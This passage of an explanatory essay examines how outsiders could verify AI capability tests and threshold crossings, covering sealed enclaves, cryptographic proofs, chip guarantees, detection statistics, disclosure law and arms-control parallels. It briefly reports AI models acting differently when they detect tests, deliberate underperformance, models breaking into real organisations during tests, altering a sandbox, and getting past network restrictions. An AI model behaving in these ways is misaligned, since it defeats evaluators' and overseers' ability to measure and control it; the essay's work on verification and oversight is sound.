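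They also calculated the odds for larger inspections. Suppose an owner presents nine fakes alongside one genuine warhead, prepares matching preloads for all of them, and has a 10% chance of getting a mismatch past the test. The chance of escaping detection in one round is 1/10 + 0.1 × 9/10, or 19%, and further rounds reduce it.

The protocol needs a genuine warhead for comparison, but there is no agreed specimen of a dangerous AI model. An AI test is more like the system of 1996 to 2002, in which the parties agreed on properties that a warhead should have. Glaser and colleagues warn that this approach is easier to fool, because an owner who knows the thresholds also knows which forms of cheating will go unnoticed. A developer that knows both the pass mark and the questions has the same advantage.

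### A sealed computer

The AI counterpart of the information barrier is a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program nobody outside can read or alter. Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who don't want the company to see their data. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

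Sealing would not help if the enclave ran the wrong program. The manufacturer therefore builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes a certificate that vouches for the matching public key. The chip can then produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write this as

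σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

Here sk is the chip's secret key. The nonce is a random number chosen by whoever requests the attestation, and it stops the operator from replaying an old attestation. The requester checks the signature and compares the hash of the code with the expected hash. They also need to know what the code does, so ideally its source is public and anyone who rebuilds the program from it gets the same hash. Otherwise, outsiders know that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not which one.

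Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to design a test that outsiders can verify:

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. An enclave starts from a published software image. It creates a fresh public key and a matching secret key, and signs an attestation that covers both the image and the public key.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the attestation. The developer encrypts the model, and the evaluator encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
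4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a further compartment, where code from either side cannot interfere with the rest of the enclave.
5. The test program produces a single overall result, R.
6. The enclave signs a statement that ties R to the hashes of the model and the test. The statement goes into a public log.

In simplified form, the final statement is

A = Sign_sk(Hash(image), Hash(model), Hash(test), R)

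Anyone who reads the log can confirm that a model with this hash got this result on a test with this hash. If the developer later sells the model, the developer can run it in another enclave, which attests to customers that they are using the model from the log. While the model is unreleased, it has no customers to make this check.

The prototype tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves. It used 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, summarising and toxic content. Nitro enclaves cannot use graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU.

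The test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the overhead relative to a GPU as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor. Most of the difference comes from not using a GPU, since the enclave only about doubled the cost of the ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable GPUs to have an overhead as small as five times.

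Memory limits also forced the team to compress the model by storing its weights less precisely. The compressed copy scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge test, while the full-precision model scored 58.9% on a GPU. An enclave can attest that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the copy is as capable as the original. A compressed copy might fail a dangerous-capability test that the original would pass.

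### Trials with real developers

In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried a similar arrangement with Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They used an Nvidia H100, the first GPU to support enclaves. Neither side risked a real secret, because GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's test.

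Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The trial did not hide everything a real test would need to hide. The evaluators could see the model's architecture and, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic could see the evaluation code.

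In August 2026, Google announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as the first test of its kind on a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The nonprofit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on reserved questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's responses.

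Both sides may also want to hide some of their code, but a hidden piece of the developer's code might copy the questions and send them out of the enclave. OpenMined's software lets each side black out parts of its code, and the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The enclave runs nothing until both sides have approved the code.

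The trial fell short of this design. Google's software for running Gemini contains proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI agreed to go ahead even though not all the code could be inspected or restricted. Outsiders could not rebuild Google's operating-system image and get an identical copy. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but in this trial the cloud company was also the developer under test.

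None of this suggests that Google cheated. It had little reason to, because Flash Lite is a smaller model that was already on sale and the technical report gives no scores. But the same gaps would matter far more if a government wanted to know whether an unreleased model could take over a network.

A test of that kind would also need more hardware. The trial used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs for its weights alone, so the enclave would have to span many chips. Speed is probably not the main obstacle. In 2023, Nvidia put the slowdown on a single H100 at less than 5%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that newer chips, with encrypted links between them, run almost as fast with this protection as without it once engineers have tuned the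 software. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

Testers would also have to put the practice network inside the enclave, or connect the model to the network in a way both sides could monitor. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make cyber tests safer, because if a model altered its harness or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the test would stop. But the chip measures each piece of software when it loads, so catching a later change would require repeated checks.

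### How much trust goes to the chip maker

Researchers have broken Intel's older SGX enclaves with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Other attacks use side channels, inferring a secret from clues such as how long a calculation takes. Duddu and He did not design their system to withstand side-channel attacks.

GPU enclaves are newer, and outsiders know less about them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) notes that the H100 and its successor, the H200, do not keep data in the GPU's own memory confidential as processor enclaves do, so users have to isolate the machine by other means. If the developer hosts the test, the evaluator's questions are in a machine the developer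 can physically reach.

Governments may not agree on a chip maker to trust. Nvidia, Intel and Amazon are all American companies, and Chinese officials might reasonably ask whether Washington could obtain the companies' signing keys. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' systems, so that each party can decide which attestation to believe. This makes a result harder to forge, but it also exposes the secrets to theft through any one of the systems. Suppose each of three systems has an independent 5% chance of having been broken. Forging all three attestations requires all three to be broken, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. A thief needs only one broken system, and the chance that at least one is broken is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

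### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require outsiders to trust a chip maker. The developer can prove a fact about the model's calculation, much as Cheesecloth proved that software flaws existed. The developer first publishes a commitment c to the model's weights, W, and then proves a statement such as "I know weights W that match c, and a model with these weights gives answer y to question x". For a whole test, the developer proves that the answers earn at least a certain score.

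According to *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026), South and colleagues showed in 2024 that a developer could prove a model's accuracy or bias in this way without revealing the model. For bank regulation, Uddin and colleagues similarly proved a fairness statistic for a small credit model on 32,768 mortgage applications, in 32 batches that took less than four seconds each. Their protocol chooses the applications at random so that a bank can't pick only the flattering ones. The nuclear inspector's random choice of detectors serves the same purpose.

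Language models are much harder because they perform many more operations. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to produce one proof for Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check it. At one proof per question, a 500-question test would take about 54 hours. That is acceptable for an important test with short answers, but the method would be far too slow for a simulated cyberattack, in which a much larger model may write millions of tokens.

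The same paper proposes a faster method, in which the developer commits to every step of the calculation and the verifier checks a small part of it. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and verifying takes about 12. But the method relies on an assumption about how models behave rather than on established cryptography, and each check shows the verifier some of the model's weights.

Another way to save time is to divide the work. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer of the model, the successive stages through which a token's data pass. Hashes link the layers, so that the developer cannot swap the output of one layer before it enters the next. With enough machines working at once, the total time is

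T = T_run + max(T₁, T₂, …, T_L)

where T_run is the time to run the model and T₁ to T_L are the proving times for its L layers. The developer waits only for the slowest layer, though the total amount of computing does not fall.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) makes the largest claim, that its framework can support DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, while keeping both the size of the proof and the time to check it constant. Third parties could then check a result on an ordinary computer, but the developer would still have to produce the proof, which takes much more computation than checking it.

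These proofs protect the developer's secret better than the evaluator's. To make the proof, the developer has to run the model on the questions, so it sees them. It must commit to the weights before the evaluator reveals the questions, or it could train the model on them first. After the test, the evaluator needs new questions. Cryptographic methods can hide both the model and the questions, but Duddu and He say such private computation reportedly takes hundreds of seconds per token.

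| | Enclave with attestation | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders must trust | The chip maker, the attestation service and the software in the enclave | Mathematical assumptions and the software that makes and checks the proof |
| Can both sides keep their secrets? | Yes, if the enclave holds | The developer can, but it sees the questions |
| Cost | Less than 5% extra on one H100, by Nvidia's figure; about 48 times the cost of a GPU in the *Attestable Audits* prototype | 388 seconds per proof for a model with 7 billion parameters |
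| Scale | A commercial model on one GPU; larger models need linked enclaves | Measured at 7 billion parameters; one framework claims to support 671 billion |
| Maturity | A trial with real secrets in 2026, with some code uninspected | Research prototypes |

Enclaves are the only practical option today when the model is large and the test is secret. Zero-knowledge proofs would suit a short, one-time test between governments that cannot agree on whose chips to trust.

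### Guarantees built into AI chips

Enclaves and proofs both verify a test that the developer has agreed to run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could also verify how a company trains its models. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which could read everything that went in and out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

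The guarantee processors could exchange signed messages and combine their records into a single claim. For example, a company could prove that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure. The processors could also enforce rules, such as requiring capability tests at regular intervals during training and stopping training if a model scored above a threshold.

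That last rule would bring AI closer to the nuclear case than any other method described here, because outsiders would not have to wait for an invitation. If the chips ran the test automatically and signed the result, the developer could no longer choose when to run the test. But somebody would still have to persuade developers to use these chips, and decide who sets the rules and who receives the results.

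The proposal also has the same difficulties as the information barrier. Owners would have to be sure that the guarantee processor did not leak their secrets, and everyone else would have to be sure that the owner had not tampered with it. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and able to resist attacks by governments, and the supply chain to be open to monitoring by all parties. In 2025 they were confident that some version was technically feasible, but they expected early versions to be less secure and to use simpler rules.

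### What a proved result leaves open

The claim that all these methods verify is a narrow one. Let f(W, T, E) be the score that a model with weights W gets on test T with elicitation E. An attestation or a proof can establish that

f(W, T, E) = s

for one particular model, test and set-up. The danger depends on the highest score that any feasible E would produce. That maximum is at least s, but the proof gives no upper limit, so a low score may only reflect poor elicitation.

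A low score may also mean that the developer trained the model to do badly on such tests. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. In principle, their chips could verify that no such training took place, but doing so without exposing the developer's methods would also be very hard.

The hash identifies a model exactly but doesn't show how it compares with the developer's other models. So portfolio blindness remains possible, and a developer could obtain a valid attestation for last year's model. Even a little further training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the version staff use a week after the test may no longer be the one in the log.

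Third parties also have to take the evaluator's word for what the secret test contains. An evaluator could submit easy questions and describe them as hard, and the attestation would still be valid. Once the evaluator no longer needs the questions, it can publish them so that anyone can check them against the hash. Rival developers or governments could also each contribute some of the questions, so that nobody would have to trust a single author.

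Even with honest questions, a test may not measure the danger people care about. In the 2026 trial, AVERI's prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm, and its staff judged whether the answers broke the benchmark's rules. Such a test measures how often a model answers prompts it should have refused, but not whether it could take over a practice network or help a novice make a virus.

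## Can anyone verify that a line has not been crossed?

A sealed computer can prove that one model got one score on one test. A high enough score settles the matter, because a company crosses a capability threshold as soon as any of its models can do what the threshold describes. Proving that a company has not crossed it is much harder. Let s(M, E) be the result that model M achieves with elicitation E, and let t be the threshold. The company has crossed if

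s(M, E) ≥ t for at least one M and one E

and has not crossed only if

s(M, E) < t for every M and every E.

One verified success is enough for an evaluator to establish that a line has been crossed. No number of failures proves that it has not been crossed, although failures can make that more believable. The evaluator also has to know which models the company has.

### What a run of failures proves

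Suppose a model succeeds at a simulated cyberattack in 5% of its attempts. An evaluator who runs the test ten times has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of seeing only failures, even though the model can carry out the attack. With a hundred runs, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

In practice the evaluator doesn't know the true rate and has to work backwards from the failures. After n failures in a row, the usual upper limit is the success rate p at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time:

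(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For ten runs this gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so ten straight failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts. For larger n, the limit is roughly 3/n. The last column below shows what that limit would mean if an attacker could try a hundred times.

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
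|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Three thousand runs of a short quiz cost little, but an attack that would take a human expert 20 hours is another matter.

A few successes show that a model can do something, but not how often. Claude Mythos Preview took over the UK institute's simulated network in three of ten attempts, so its true success rate could have been anywhere from roughly 7% to 65%. If developers had set the threshold at one complete attack, the model would clearly have crossed it, but if they had set it at "succeeds at least half the time", ten runs would have been too few to tell. It is therefore easier to prove that a model has crossed a threshold based on a single success, though a model will sometimes cross one by luck.

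All these figures assume the runs are independent. Ten runs with the same poor prompt may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one run.

### Why a clean result may not last

More runs do not correct for weak elicitation. If the testers give the model bad tools, a thousand failed runs will only give a precise estimate of its performance with those tools. A result can also go out of date without any change to the model, because someone may later write a better harness or pay for more computing time. Some models behave differently when they detect a test.

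Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how far testing falls behind. They place dangers on a single scale and assume that a model always fails tests above its true level, y. The hardest test it passes then gives a lower bound on y. If r measures how well the tests cover each stretch of the scale, and r is constant, the chance that testers have noticed a model crossing a threshold y* is

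1 − e^(−r(y − y*))

At the moment of crossing, y equals y* and the chance of detection is zero. If we measure the scale in months of AI progress and r is 0.5 per month, the chance of detection is 63% when the model is two months past the threshold and reaches 95% only at six months. On average, the hardest test the model has passed is about two months behind its true level.

Bova and colleagues recommend splitting effort between tests close to the current frontier and much harder ones, so that a sudden jump in ability doesn't go unnoticed for long. Detection can lag even if nobody cheats. Their single scale of ability is a big simplification, since a model can be excellent at hacking and poor at biology.

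Public use has supplied some of the evidence that tests miss. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of ability. Customers try far more prompts and tools than any evaluator can, and an unreleased model has no record of such use.

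Anthropic's claim that the model could not yet automate the company's research posed a similar problem, because it rested primarily on the survey of 16 employees. METR could again draw on impressions from the model's public use.

### Models that nobody has declared

Even perfect tests cover only the models evaluators know about. Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2 in August 2026 is the best-known example of a developer declaring a model it had no plans to release. The report also described Model 1, which thezvi summarises as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

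Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates "many different exploratory versions" that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Most of these versions are probably weaker than Model 2 or close copies of it, but outsiders have no list to check.

Anthropic decides which of its internal models to describe. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety framework, requires a risk report to cover every publicly available model, but an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic makes such a determination between reports, it has 30 days from then to publish an analysis, but the determination may come well after staff begin using the model.

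For internal models, the relevant risks are high-stakes misalignment and automated research. Anthropic would not have to include an internal model whose only remarkable ability was breaking into networks. It may include extra models voluntarily, but readers cannot infer from a model's absence that it is harmless or doesn't exist.

A sincere company may also leave out things it has not noticed. Anthropic did not discover that its models had broken into real organisations during tests until it reviewed old test runs after the break-in at Hugging Face. Thezvi asks why anyone should be confident that Anthropic's monitoring would catch the next such event.

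### What the law requires

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a developer must publish a report before it makes a new frontier model available to third parties. A model that never leaves the company doesn't trigger that duty. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This framework must cover internal use, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but companies may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

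The confidential reports to California's Office of Emergency Services come closest to a duty to declare internal models. An analysis by the California Legislature describes them as summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office therefore does not receive the assessments themselves, and the law does not require an inventory of models. Plural, which tracks state bills, notes that the reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and rivals cannot use that law to obtain them.

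New York based the final version of its RAISE Act largely on California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, including from internal use, and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, contrasts California's public reports with the Act's disclosures, which go directly to regulators. Under the code, a developer sends a safety report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. The Act generally excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. Its preamble also exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could disagree about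 whether this exemption covers a model like Model 2, which produced code and data for a company that sells AI.

| Rule | What a developer must report about a model it uses only internally | Who sees it | What can go unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk; some safety incidents | The state's emergency office | The number of models, their test scores and the full assessments |
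| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | How it manages internal risk in general; some safety incidents | The public sees the framework and the state sees the incidents | A public account of each model's abilities |
| EU code of practice | Usually nothing before the model reaches the market | The EU's AI Office | Most models that stay in research or purely internal use |
| Anthropic's own policy | A risk analysis, if Anthropic judges the model significantly riskier than earlier ones | The public, with redactions | Models below that level, or notable only for cyber or biological abilities |

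Under these rules, a rival developer or a foreign government would not learn promptly that an internal model had crossed a threshold. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wants companies to disclose breakthrough capabilities closer to when they notice them. A reader of the article asked whether governments could require disclosure without leading developers to hide their models. A company that honestly declares its models attracts scrutiny that a company with a secret model avoids, so a disclosure requirement needs some way to find omissions.

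### Looking for what a declaration leaves out

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and both leave records. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access to a site if the two didn't match.

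Comparing a company's computing records with its chip capacity can show whether it could have hidden a large training run. SB 53 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A run of that size takes about 2.9 million chip-days on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A company with 100,000 such chips has 9 million chip-days in a 90-day quarter. If its records account for 8 million, the remaining 1 million are too few for such a run. But if better training methods cut the computing needed for the same ability by two-thirds, the run would take only 0.96 million chip-days, and the company could hide it in the unrecorded time.

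A company could also split a training run among several firms or countries, which makes the accounting harder. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain abilities without a new training run if they get more computing time when people use them. He therefore treats computing records as a warning indicator. They can show that a company has probably trained a large undeclared model, but not what the model can do.

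Employees may know about a model that is missing from the records given to outsiders. SB 53 protects whistleblowers inside AI companies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), though it mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice an omission. Staff can report breaches of the company's policy anonymously, and Anthropic says it will protect them from retaliation. If it confirms a serious breach, it must tell its board but does not have to tell the public.

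Suppose each of those 200 people has a 1% chance per year of speaking up about a hidden model. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would speak up in a given year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If fear of dismissal reduced each person's chance to 0.1%, the total would fall to 18%. Their decisions would not really be independent, because they share an employer and would hear about the same dismissals. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October could therefore weaken this check even if the company had good reasons for it.

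Unannounced inspections would make hiding a model riskier, but a model is much easier to move than a missile. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a paperback. Inspectors are more likely to find traces of it in computing logs, staff accounts or code that refers to it than to find the file itself. Even if they found the file, they would have to run it to learn what it could do.

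### When access exposes secrets

Each of these checks would show inspectors things they did not need to know. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A country will not accept a deal unless it can detect cheating by the other side, but the access it needs to do so may also reveal the other side's weaknesses, which it could exploit.

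They model a state that might secretly build weapons and another that monitors it. Leaving out their discount for delay, the first state will keep to a deal only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt. S is the benefit of the deal, which the state would lose if the other side found out. G is what the state would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying to build them. The left side is the expected loss from discovery, which includes λ because the other side also finds out if arming succeeds. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

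Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 20 and k is 1. Monitoring then has to detect cheating only about 6% of the time if G is 30, but about 44% of the time if G is 60. A capability that could bring a decisive advantage therefore requires much closer monitoring than one that brings a modest gain.

τ also has an upper limit. As inspectors see more, the monitoring state learns more that would help it in a war or an arms race, until it would rather use that information than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating is no higher than the maximum level that is safe for the inspected state. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

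Their most striking case is Iraq before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at sites linked to Saddam Hussein's personal security. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded him, and American spies had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A developer that refuses an inspector may be hiding a dangerous model, or may only want to protect its training methods.

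Inspections can also reveal weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have exposed what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". An AI company whose internal models were less impressive than investors believed would have the same reason to keep inspectors out. The great powers could still limit large warships in that period without inspections, because spies and journalists could see the ships being built.

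American and Soviet negotiators found a way around the problem in the 1980s, when they agreed to eliminate land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 treaty instead allowed limited inspections, including the use of a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. AI researchers are developing sealed tests with the same aim.

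Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could hold the secrets and reveal only whether a country was complying. An outside evaluator at an AI company has the same role. Both sides have to trust the third party to report a violation and to keep spies out, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that it would keep spies out.

Daley thinks the dilemma will be worse for AI. To check the size of a training run, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. Even a series of brief compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The other side could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

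Daley describes a loop in which a country that fears spying restricts access, which leaves the other side with more doubt and leads it to demand more access. Better tools for analysing the data can make the loop worse, because they reveal more secrets as well as more cheating. Coe and Vaynman are more hopeful about technology, because satellites made it possible to limit missiles in fixed silos without inspections. The two views are compatible, since a satellite can observe a data centre from outside without anyone's cooperation, while Daley is mostly worried about records that a country has to hand over.

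He proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that monitors could separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected country could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody has shown this would work for a large computing site against a hostile state.

### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. They had once asked for 20 inspections a year and had come down to seven. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work, and they never resolved either dispute. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

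Daley points out that no seismologist had calculated either number. Suppose there were 70 suspicious tremors a year and one of them was a bomb. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 4% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 10% chance with seven. But they would have gone to the most suspicious sites first, and a government planning a secret test would have had to consider what it would lose if they found it. Three inspections might therefore have been enough to deter cheating, or even seven might have been too few. A scientist could estimate the odds of detection, but each government had to decide how much spying and how much risk of an undetected test it would accept.

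Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who found that politicians also used technical doubts for their own ends. Opponents of a test ban could assume that muffling an explosion in an underground cavity was easy, and argue that any remaining chance of cheating was too much. Supporters could point out that such a cavity would be hard to build and that a country would suffer badly if caught. Both sides had real evidence, but neither could use it to determine the right standard for verification.

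Coe and Vaynman give politics a smaller role. In their view, domestic fights over verification are bitter because the inspections that would satisfy one country's hawks would expose too many of the other's secrets. If inspections had done the Soviet Union no harm, Khrushchev could have agreed to seven or more. They assume that with enough access the chance of detecting cheating can approach certainty. That is plausible for a missile factory or a large training run, but not for an AI capability, because even a developer with complete access to its own model cannot be sure what better elicitation would reveal. An agreement not to cross a capability threshold would therefore leave room for political judgement even if nobody had any secrets.

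The parties would have to decide, for example, whether a hundred failed attempts were enough or three thousand were needed. They would also have to agree on how large an undeclared training run they could tolerate and how soon they needed to find a larger one. Daley warns that discovering a forbidden run after the company has trained and copied the model is informative but comes too late to serve as a warning. Opponents of the agreement could always name an untried prompt or an unvisited data centre.

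Daley proposes that the parties test their monitoring methods together before they negotiate, using forms of cheating agreed on in advance. Independent teams would repeat the tests, and a trusted panel would publish the error rates without explaining how to evade detection. An international group of scientists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban. AI developers replace their models within months, so Daley wants short rounds of testing that can start unofficially, with laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists taking part.

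## Who would keep such a norm, and what would a crossing trigger?

Even a well-verified mark changes little unless people have decided beforehand what should follow. American law already required sanctions when India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices in 1998, but no government or company had promised to do anything when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the UK institute's practice network. Consequences written into law can also be weakened. Congress let President Clinton waive many of the 1998 sanctions within months.

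Nobody is yet in charge of such a norm for AI. Developers write rules for themselves, the US government intervenes case by case, and the European Union has legal powers over models on its market. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, which is different from declaring a dangerous capability.

### When knowledge alone is enough

Suppose developers A and B both know that an AI system has crossed a threshold, and each must decide whether to stop training stronger models. The table shows their payoffs, with A's first.

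| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company does best to stop if the other stops, and to continue if the other continues. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each would continue only if it doubted the other would stop, so a public mark and an earlier promise to stop may be enough to get both to stop.

If the payoff for continuing alone rises from 2 to 4, A and B each do better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each by stopping together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and here a mark has no effect unless continuing also brings an expected penalty of more than 1.

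People who disagree about AI agreements often disagree about which of these games the companies are playing. An executive who fears losing control of the next model will see the first game, while one who thinks a few months' lead will decide the market will see the second.

### If-then commitments

A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer describes if-then commitments, the usual way of attaching a consequence to a capability. A developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or development until it does. The primer's example is a model that could give a malicious user a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could offer the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such help from it, and store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. If the developer could not meet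 both conditions, it should not release the model or even keep a copy.

The storage rule matters most for unreleased models. Anyone who steals a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so a crossing calls for better security even if the developer never releases the model.

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still accept the same commitment, because someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects to pay for little more than tests. The primer recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards are due when tests suggest the capability is near.

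By mid-2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published policies of this type, but they differed in how firmly they committed to act when a model crossed a threshold. OpenAI would not release a model it rated above "medium" after accounting for safeguards, or further develop one it rated above "high". Anthropic promised to pause whenever it could not put in place the safeguards that a threshold required. Google would decide case by case which safeguards to apply at a given threshold.

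Developers have mostly kept their less demanding promises. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger protections around Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's weapons threshold. Developers have been less reliable about the promise to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace.

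In effect, Anthropic had concluded that it was in a prisoner's dilemma. That may be right, but any developer can use the same argument, and if all of them do, nobody stops. The new condition is also hard to apply, because a company cannot easily tell how far ahead it is when its rivals keep their best models private.

OpenAI's policy changed too. The primer read the original framework as requiring a pause in development if a model reached "critical". By the time Astra reached that level in 2026, OpenAI had revised the framework, and it responded by restricting access to the model's strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI might have argued that Astra also complied with the original rule, because that rule applied to a model's rating after safeguards.

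OpenAI paused training in September 2026 because a model had got past its network restrictions, not because one had crossed a capability threshold.

### Does it pay to hide a crossing?

A developer whose own tests show that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold can declare it or keep quiet. Let G be what the developer gains by hiding the crossing, p the probability that outsiders find out, and F what it then loses. Hiding pays when

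G > pF

If G is 10 and F is 50, the two sides are equal when p is 20%, so honesty is worthwhile only if outsiders have at least that chance of discovering the crossing.

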